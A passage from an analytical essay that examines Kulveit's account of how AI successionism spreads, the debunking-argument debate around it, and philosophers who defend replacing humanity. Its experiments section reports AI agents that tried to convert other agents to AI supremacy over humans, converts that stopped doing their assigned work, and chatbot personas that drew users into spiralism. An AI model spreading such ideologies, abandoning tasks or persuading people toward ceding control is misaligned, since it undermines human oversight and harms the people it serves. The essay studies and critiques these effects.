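Kulveit doesn't expect people to destroy themselves outright, as the Xhosa did. He thinks ideas are more likely to succeed because people spend money and effort spreading them through AI. When a commenter asked for examples, his first was people who come to see AIs as our rightful successors and give them resources. He expects gradual disempowerment to "probably feel fine" to the people living through it, because they will have developed a culture in which giving the future to AI counts as moral progress. Successionism would be part of that culture. Votes and property would offer little protection, since people would use them to hand over more to AI.

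In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, another co-author, described how this might sound. The resources that support people who no longer work could instead be used to simulate perhaps millions of virtual beings, more sympathetic than humans and morally superior to them. Keeping a "legacy human" around would begin to look irresponsible.

Sahoo calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing". People notice when they lose their jobs, but if their values shift, they judge the shift by their new values. This makes the claim hard to check, because people would be just as content if AI had really improved their lives. Sahoo proposes an index of how much of a society's culture people still make, select and share with one another. This would be measurable, but it tracks how much people do rather than how well they live, so someone who enjoys a good novel by an AI would lower the index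 without having lost anything.

### Indifference, wealth and taste

Several readers objected that the Xhosa essay's argument also implies things that haven't happened. One wrote that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to spread, yet global culture hasn't turned against the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. If ideas aren't selected for helping humans survive, that implies they will be indifferent to people rather than hostile. Douglas concedes that it is unclear whether ideas that spread only among AIs would harm humans. He worries because many of the worst human pandemics came from animals, but that comparison leaves out the animal diseases that never affected people.

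Kulveit's parasitic ideas are a better answer. If people hold money and computing power, an idea that gets them to pay for its copying will spread more than one that doesn't, even though nothing in the process favours hurting them. But this restores part of the old limit, because an idea that depends on human money spreads less well when it ruins its donors. The limit would disappear only if AIs controlled enough resources of their own, so the cultural argument depends heavily on the economic one.

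Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, disputes this part of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that culture has had to keep people productive, and that this constraint will disappear once AI does the work. But he expects people to keep owning most of the capital, so they would still decide as consumers which culture succeeds. They also have a strong instinct not to die. People exploited by AI-made culture would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who flourished.

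Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that economists tend to take consumers' preferences as given, although culture largely creates them, so whoever makes most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He pointed to Elon Musk, whose views he says can be influenced by anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. Davidson answered that humans will own the AIs that make the culture, and that the ideas that were bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence. One of Kulveit's co-authors doubted that ownership would help much, because companies already compete to produce clickbait and would have their AIs do the same.

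Another participant brought up Voltaire, whose hostile opinions the court of Louis XVI tolerated because hardly anyone else was as witty. If AI makes witty writing cheap, people who favour humanity could afford to produce enough of it, and readers could choose the side they liked. This is a good answer to the fear that AIs will win by producing more writing. It is less convincing against Kulveit's point about preferences, since those readers would have formed their tastes among AIs. But the Musk example shows only that wealth doesn't protect people from bad ideas. Kulveit needs the stronger claim that such ideas could make most people lose most of what they own, and so far he has no example of that.

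Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the disempowerment argument doesn't require AIs to be unusually persuasive. Suppose AIs are slightly misaligned and spend part of what they earn on worthless projects. People who delegate to them still get ahead of people who don't, so each delegator's share of human wealth grows while humanity's share of total wealth shrinks. The delegators then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, including AI rights and successionism. This applies Kulveit's dissonance mechanism to anyone who profits from delegation, a far larger group than the builders of AI. Successionism would then begin as an excuse for a loss of control already under way, which reverses the usual order.

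### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can test whether ideologies can spread from one AI to another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set six AI agents to work on a shared coding project. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as editing files and messaging other agents.) They gave one agent an ideology and the aim of spreading it. The four ideologies tested were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AIs, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. They counted an agent as converted if its own notes clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

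Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash converted to AI supremacy, but those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 did not. Some converts stopped doing their assigned work, though they rarely did anything seriously harmful. Harmful ideologies generally spread less well than benign ones. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune to them, and warned agents sometimes talked converts out of their beliefs.

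In another experiment, agents met in pairs and kept only their files from one meeting to the next. Some ideologies lasted through many meetings, but others softened as each agent reworded them. In one chain, AI supremacy turned into a plan to wait until humans had set some goals. In another, a stance on AI rights became a general practice of taking other minds seriously. This fits Kulveit's guess that AIs will mostly pass on successionist ideas in milder forms.

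Other results fit Kulveit's account less well. Many of the messages focused on consciousness and persistence, as the spiral personas do, but these themes were about as common in messages that the researchers had not yet selected for their ability to spread. Language models seem to connect these themes with spreading ideas even before any selection, so selection may explain less of the spiral personas' character than Kulveit supposes. In an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, messages alone failed to spread, partly because the agents distrusted posts and partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. On Moltbook itself, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts but no evidence of great success, and they call the present threat real but limited.

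These experiments show that an AI can sometimes convert another AI to the view that AIs should dominate humans, which Kulveit's argument requires. They don't show that the view would then spread to humans, because no people took part. An agent with an almost empty memory is much easier to convert than a person with a lifetime of other beliefs, and a warning that protects a model may protect a person less.

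The spiral personas are still the best-documented case of ideas spreading from AIs to people. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025. That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's daily users, whom Lopez had put at 190 million, although she could find only people who posted in public. Citing an article in The Verge, Brinsa (2026) adds in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement.

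The timing also suggests that spiralism came mainly from one model producing similar personas in separate conversations, rather than from people passing it to one another. Lopez saw a marked drop in August 2025, which she attributes to OpenAI's withdrawal of ChatGPT 4o. If other people's posts had been the main source, removing one model should have made less difference. Loupia describes the belief as still gaining followers a year later. Within days of the withdrawal, users had campaigned successfully to bring 4o back. This is the nearest thing yet to what Kulveit fears, people spending their own effort to keep an AI persona going, though many of the campaigners may simply have liked the model.

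## Whether explaining the spread of successionism counts against it

Kulveit sets out to explain why successionism may spread "irrespective of" its truth, but he also calls it "both false and dangerous". One commenter saw a tension here, since someone who already believes a view is false will naturally favour an explanation of its spread that leaves out the reasons for holding it. Kulveit never says his explanation proves successionism false, and he puts his direct arguments against it in an appendix. Still, a reader who accepts the explanation will probably think less of successionism, and philosophers have tried to work out when that reaction is reasonable.

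### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument attacks the justification for a belief by pointing to what caused it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the standard form:

1. Causal premise: some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

In the simplest case, someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin. The coin has no connection with the truth, so once she realises how she formed the belief, she can't reasonably keep it. Motivated thinking is more common, as when a doting mother admires what her son does but would have admired the opposite just as much.

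*The Memetics of AI Successionism* contains versions of both premises. Kulveit holds that successionism spreads mainly because it relieves cognitive dissonance. A story can do that whether it is true or false, so the epistemic premise is easy to grant. The causal premise is much harder to establish, because it has to be strong enough for the argument to avoid the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from.

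Kahane illustrates the fallacy with a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, anyone rejecting them would have to find fault with Marx's reasons. Almost every belief has some irrelevant causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity. A debunking argument works only if the irrelevant cause explains the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth played a part in it.

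Kulveit's essay doesn't go that far. Suppose an AI researcher feels bad about her work, starts reading moral philosophy to feel better, and finds an argument for succession that stands up to criticism. Discomfort started her search, but the argument now supports her belief. Kahane distinguishes this later justification from rationalisation, in which the wish to believe also shapes how the person judges the reasons. In the discussion under the essay, Kulveit comes close to alleging rationalisation. He says people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position about value or the far future, so those without philosophical discipline will tend to adopt theories that fit what they already believed. This may well be true of many successionists, but he presents it as his impression, and it doesn't apply to those who have that discipline.

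Another problem is that memetics explains why a belief is common, while a debunking argument needs to explain why a particular person holds it. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, made a more modest claim that avoids this problem. When everybody shares an attitude, their agreement looks like evidence for it, but it no longer counts as evidence if an evolutionary explanation shows that they would all have had the attitude anyway. Similarly, if successionism would spread through AI labs whether or not it was true, its popularity there is no reason to believe it.

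Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too much. Arguments about value often end in an intuition that nobody can justify further, and if that intuition is debunked, the belief may have no other support. Some arguments for succession end this way, for example in the feeling that a greater mind simply matters more. But Kahane points out that debunking a belief about value presupposes that there are objective truths about value, since otherwise the belief has nothing to fail to track. Kulveit describes the nature of ethics as an unsolved problem, so he can't simply assume that such truths exist. This difficulty doesn't arise for the claim that AI succession is inevitable, because that claim is a prediction.

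Even a successful debunking argument shows only that people aren't justified in holding a belief. The belief could still be true, so Kulveit needs other arguments for calling it "false".

### Ngo's criticism and Kulveit's replies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that memetic forces are powerful and underrated, but voted the essay down. He thought it probably set back the understanding of large ideologies because it tied a general theory so closely to one opponent. He compared it to a course on cognitive biases that kept using Republicans as its main example. He would have preferred three essays: a neutral account of how ideologies spread that both sides could accept, then a rebuttal of successionism, then an account of why successionism spreads. Ngo admitted he had made a similar mistake when he introduced a general idea about power through an attack on "wokeness". He later became reluctant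 to send that piece to people with different politics.

He also called it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. The order matters for logic as well as manners, because if successionists have good reasons, those reasons may be why they believe, and then the causal premise fails. Kahane would not insist on Ngo's order in every case, since he distinguishes whether a person's belief is justified from whether somebody could justify it. Even so, a writer who hasn't examined the reasons has little basis for saying that they don't explain the belief.

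Ngo's sharpest point was that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. He saw the essay as a new weapon that the AI safety memeplex had developed against its rival. Both sides had been psychologising each other for years, he added, but the essay was much more sophisticated than calling people neurotic.

The essay Ngo had in mind would be easy to begin. The editor who curated Kulveit's essay wondered whether believing that AI catastrophe is very likely might be the comfortable position. Someone who already expects to lose is hurt less by further bad news and doesn't have to think that the fate of the cosmos depends on her own failings. According to another commenter, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that belief in AI risk appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have a secret and important insight. The parallel with successionism isn't exact, because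 Kulveit expects comforting stories about AI to promise a good future, and the prospect of doom doesn't. But expecting doom has other comforts, and if these explained why people worry about AI, the explanation would count against the worry as much as Kulveit's counts against successionism.

Kulveit accepted much of this. He replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the "doom" memeplex and had collected notes on it, but had nothing close to a draft. He thought this subject was less neglected because others had already written about it for LessWrong readers. He defended using a case study, saying that readers otherwise don't see the point of the theory, but agreed that he could have used several.

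He also remarked that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. He meant that any example would have caused some controversy. But if such explanations weaken true and false ideologies alike, finding successionism less attractive after reading the essay doesn't show that it is mistaken.

Some readers thought Ngo had his priorities wrong. One said that people in the AI industry who openly want to replace humanity endanger it, and that the essay brilliantly explained how someone comes to want this. Another cared far more about preventing succession than about understanding memeplexes. These are reasons to oppose successionism, but they don't make the essay's explanation more likely to be correct.

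### Whether the method would undermine every belief

Another commenter feared that Kulveit's approach would discredit almost every belief. The commenter appealed to process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The commenter described it as a theory of what makes a belief true, but a justified belief can still be false, as when someone trusts a good thermometer that happens to give a false reading. With that correction, the objection is that if people believe things almost entirely to relieve tension, then almost nobody, including Kulveit, is justified in believing anything.

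Kulveit answered that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving dissonance, and that many spread because they are useful. This is enough to defend ordinary factual beliefs. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* describes a similar contrast. Evolution plausibly made human perception reliable because seeing accurately helped our ancestors survive, but there is no comparable reason to think it made our moral beliefs accurate.

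The objection is much harder to escape for beliefs about value. Kulveit's complaint that successionism has no practical use also applies partly to the rival belief that humanity ought to continue. That belief doesn't help anyone predict events, and evolution gave us strong reasons to care about our descendants whether or not they matter objectively. Kahane argues that anyone who tries to debunk particular moral beliefs faces this problem, because the argument against one belief threatens to undermine the rest. Kulveit could say that the pro-human belief at least helps people cooperate, but that would explain why the belief is useful without showing that it is true.

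Another commenter complained that nobody does work that might falsify the theory. The commenter wrote that the idea that a view spreads because it is convenient for one's enemies is very old, and that scientific-sounding words like "memetics" give it unearned authority. In the commenter's opinion, most people who take up the subject have little interest in experiments because they want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong. This last remark explains a view by the motives of the people who hold it, which is what the commenter objects to.

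The complaint is right about Kulveit's confident prediction that some comforting ideology will emerge, which nothing could refute because he doesn't say when it will emerge or what it will be. But a survey could refute his prediction about closeness to AI development.

### Philosophers who defend replacement

Kulveit also doubted that good arguments explain successionism because, he said, close to zero philosophers endorse the forms he discusses, and people with some philosophical competence see clear mistakes in them. The broader claim that philosophers reject replacement has exceptions. Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives.

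Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty. He starts from the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves. This holds even though the people in the worse future would never have existed if we had chosen differently. He finds no good reason to treat benefits differently from harms, so he concludes that we should also make the future much better when that takes only a small sacrifice from us, even if it changes who lives in it. Since artificial beings could get more well-being out of the same land, energy and materials, he argues that we should give those resources to them.

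He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would die out comfortably over generations, and might keep a few small communities for diversity. He leaves open whether replacement would be a duty or merely "the good and decent thing". The step most open to doubt is the claim that little would be lost. Many people care deeply about whether there will be humans after them, and for them the end of humanity would be an enormous loss, however comfortable the last generation was.

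Shiller regards this attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race, and asks readers to set it aside. This is a debunking argument against the other side. The argument works if people offer their attachment as evidence that humans are objectively better than any possible successor. It works less well against someone who just wants her grandchildren to have a future, since parents who favour their own children aren't making a mistake about whose children are best.

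In *After the Humans are Gone*, the Binghamton University philosopher Dietrich reaches a similar conclusion from a much darker view of people. He argues that humans are causing a mass extinction, and that evolution built tendencies to rape, child abuse and racism into us too deeply for education to remove. He concludes that we should build machines that have "the better angels of our nature" and then "exit, stage left", a proposal he had already made in *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2001). The argument is weak because evolved tendencies can still respond to law and upbringing. Rates of violence vary enormously between societies with the same evolutionary history. Dietrich's argument also relies heavily on the contempt for humanity that Kulveit lists among successionism's ingredients.

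Two philosophers in about two decades is still close to zero, and neither defends the thermodynamic argument of effective accelerationism. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* takes the milder position that creating artificial beings could make human lives more meaningful, which doesn't require replacing anybody. But Shiller's paper sets out its assumptions and answers objections, so anyone it persuaded would have been persuaded by an argument. He says that sceptics may read it as a reductio, a reason to reject one of the assumptions because the conclusion is unacceptable. Both philosophers also published long before the recent surge in AI, when far fewer people felt a discomfort about AI that such views could relieve.

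### Resisting the pressure

Kulveit hopes that knowing about the process can act as a "weak antibody". He advises people to pause when they find a surprisingly elegant way out of their discomfort about AI, especially one that makes them heroic or enlightened. He also suggests ordinary ways of handling tension, such as spending time in nature or sitting with the feeling. The advice is sensible for any flattering belief, but he gives no evidence that it works on people. The warning that protected AI agents against self-spreading ideas is encouraging only by analogy.

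The advice also applies to Kulveit's own side. He calls making good arguments against successionism "the great ideological project of our generation", which makes a hero of anyone who takes it up. Suspicion can also go too far. One commenter admitted to turning the idea that beliefs merely reduce friction into a "totalizing worldview" based on about four convincing things.

Kulveit also wants better ways to manage the dissonance itself, and briefly points to Anna Salamon's concept of "bridging heuristics", which are roughly rules of thumb for respecting two ethical principles that seem to conflict. For instance, an AI researcher torn between loyalty to her colleagues and fear of what they are building might agree with them in advance on what would make her leave. This would ease some of the tension without her having to believe anything false. One commenter suggested helping people to be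 comfortable with uncertainty about AI, so that they feel less need for a story that resolves it.

Kulveit warns against basing pro-human ideologies on the claim that AI can't do very much, because that claim will fail as AI improves. He also thinks flat denials that AIs could matter morally are unsound, and that AIs will undermine them by arguing on their own behalf. Another commenter mentioned "clankerism", the half-joking use of racist rhetoric against AIs, as a meme that might survive better because it doesn't depend on AIs being incapable. That may be true, but hostility to AIs gives no reason to value humans.

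One reader turned Kulveit's arguments into slogans, including "Let our children decide AI" and "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism", and then felt bad about making ammunition for the conflict Ngo had described. Someone replied that survival means winning, which requires good ammunition. The slogan about fascism shows the drawback of this approach, because it makes the accusation without the reasoning behind it.

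### Arguments for keeping humans

The essay's appendix lists arguments that Kulveit considers both true and capable of spreading. Several replies came from self-described Unionists. *Unionists vs. Separatists* (soycarts, 2025) contrasts them with Separatists, who want to keep human objectives apart from those of AI. Many Unionists hope humanity will survive, so they are not necessarily successionists.

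Kulveit opens by arguing that individual people could become much smarter and wiser than they are now, and that humanity as a whole is even further from its limits. If a wiser humanity decided after reflection to hand over to AI, that would be very different from losing control through blind competition. A Unionist replied that human biology improves far more slowly than AI does, and that the world still has plenty of conflict decades after the founding of the United Nations. Shiller adds that nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, so it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch. But slow improvement is a reason to wait longer, if waiting is possible. The Unionist thought an ideal world might well pause AI development but that it was too late, so the disagreement is largely about whether anyone can still slow AI down.

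Another critic thought this argument conceded too much, because successionists could agree that handover should come later and start preparing for it. The critic added that most people would not want their descendants to dwindle away even if human intelligence had reached its limit. The critic is right that potential isn't the main reason people want humanity to continue. But Kulveit's argument may still persuade someone who doesn't share that wish, since it gives even a successionist a reason to wait.

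A different argument against replacing humanity is that it could permanently destroy something precious that we have not yet understood. People understand consciousness, meaning and value poorly, and much of what is good about humans may be too subtle to put into words. The Unionist who sees AI as the best guard against the extinction of all intelligence can reply that extinction by some other cause would be just as permanent.

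Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human future is worth 5, a future of conscious AIs 10, and a future of AIs that feel nothing 0. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the AIs would be conscious, replacing humanity now has an expected value of 7. If people first find out whether AIs are conscious and then choose the better future, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. Waiting is therefore better unless the risk of losing everything in the meantime exceeds about 18 per cent. But waiting helps only if people can eventually find out, and Shiller considers it very reasonable to think that we may never know whether an artificial mind is conscious. If we never can, the calculation favours replacement by 7 to 5, though only for someone who accepts those values and ignores what people living now want.

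Kulveit says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to decide on extinction for all future humans, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. The voluntary decline Shiller describes would avoid force, but nearly everyone would have to give up having children, and Shiller thinks people may have a right to have them. Kulveit's appeal to ancestors is weaker, since they also wanted many things we are glad to have abandoned.

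Kulveit's last main argument is that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get would be good. The conclusion of Shiller's paper applies only if designers can choose what their creations are like, so it doesn't support replacement by whatever AI wins a commercial race.

Persuasive AIs make it easier to slide into successionism. Kulveit points out that some ChatGPT 4o personas have already won people over, though few would want 4o to run the future. A Unionist objected that flaws in today's models don't show that more capable ones will be worse, and that more capable ones could solve the problem if humans engineer them correctly. This is true, but Kulveit's point is that an AI can become better at winning moral arguments without becoming better at ethics. People who found a future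 AI's case for succession convincing would still need another way to tell whether it was right.
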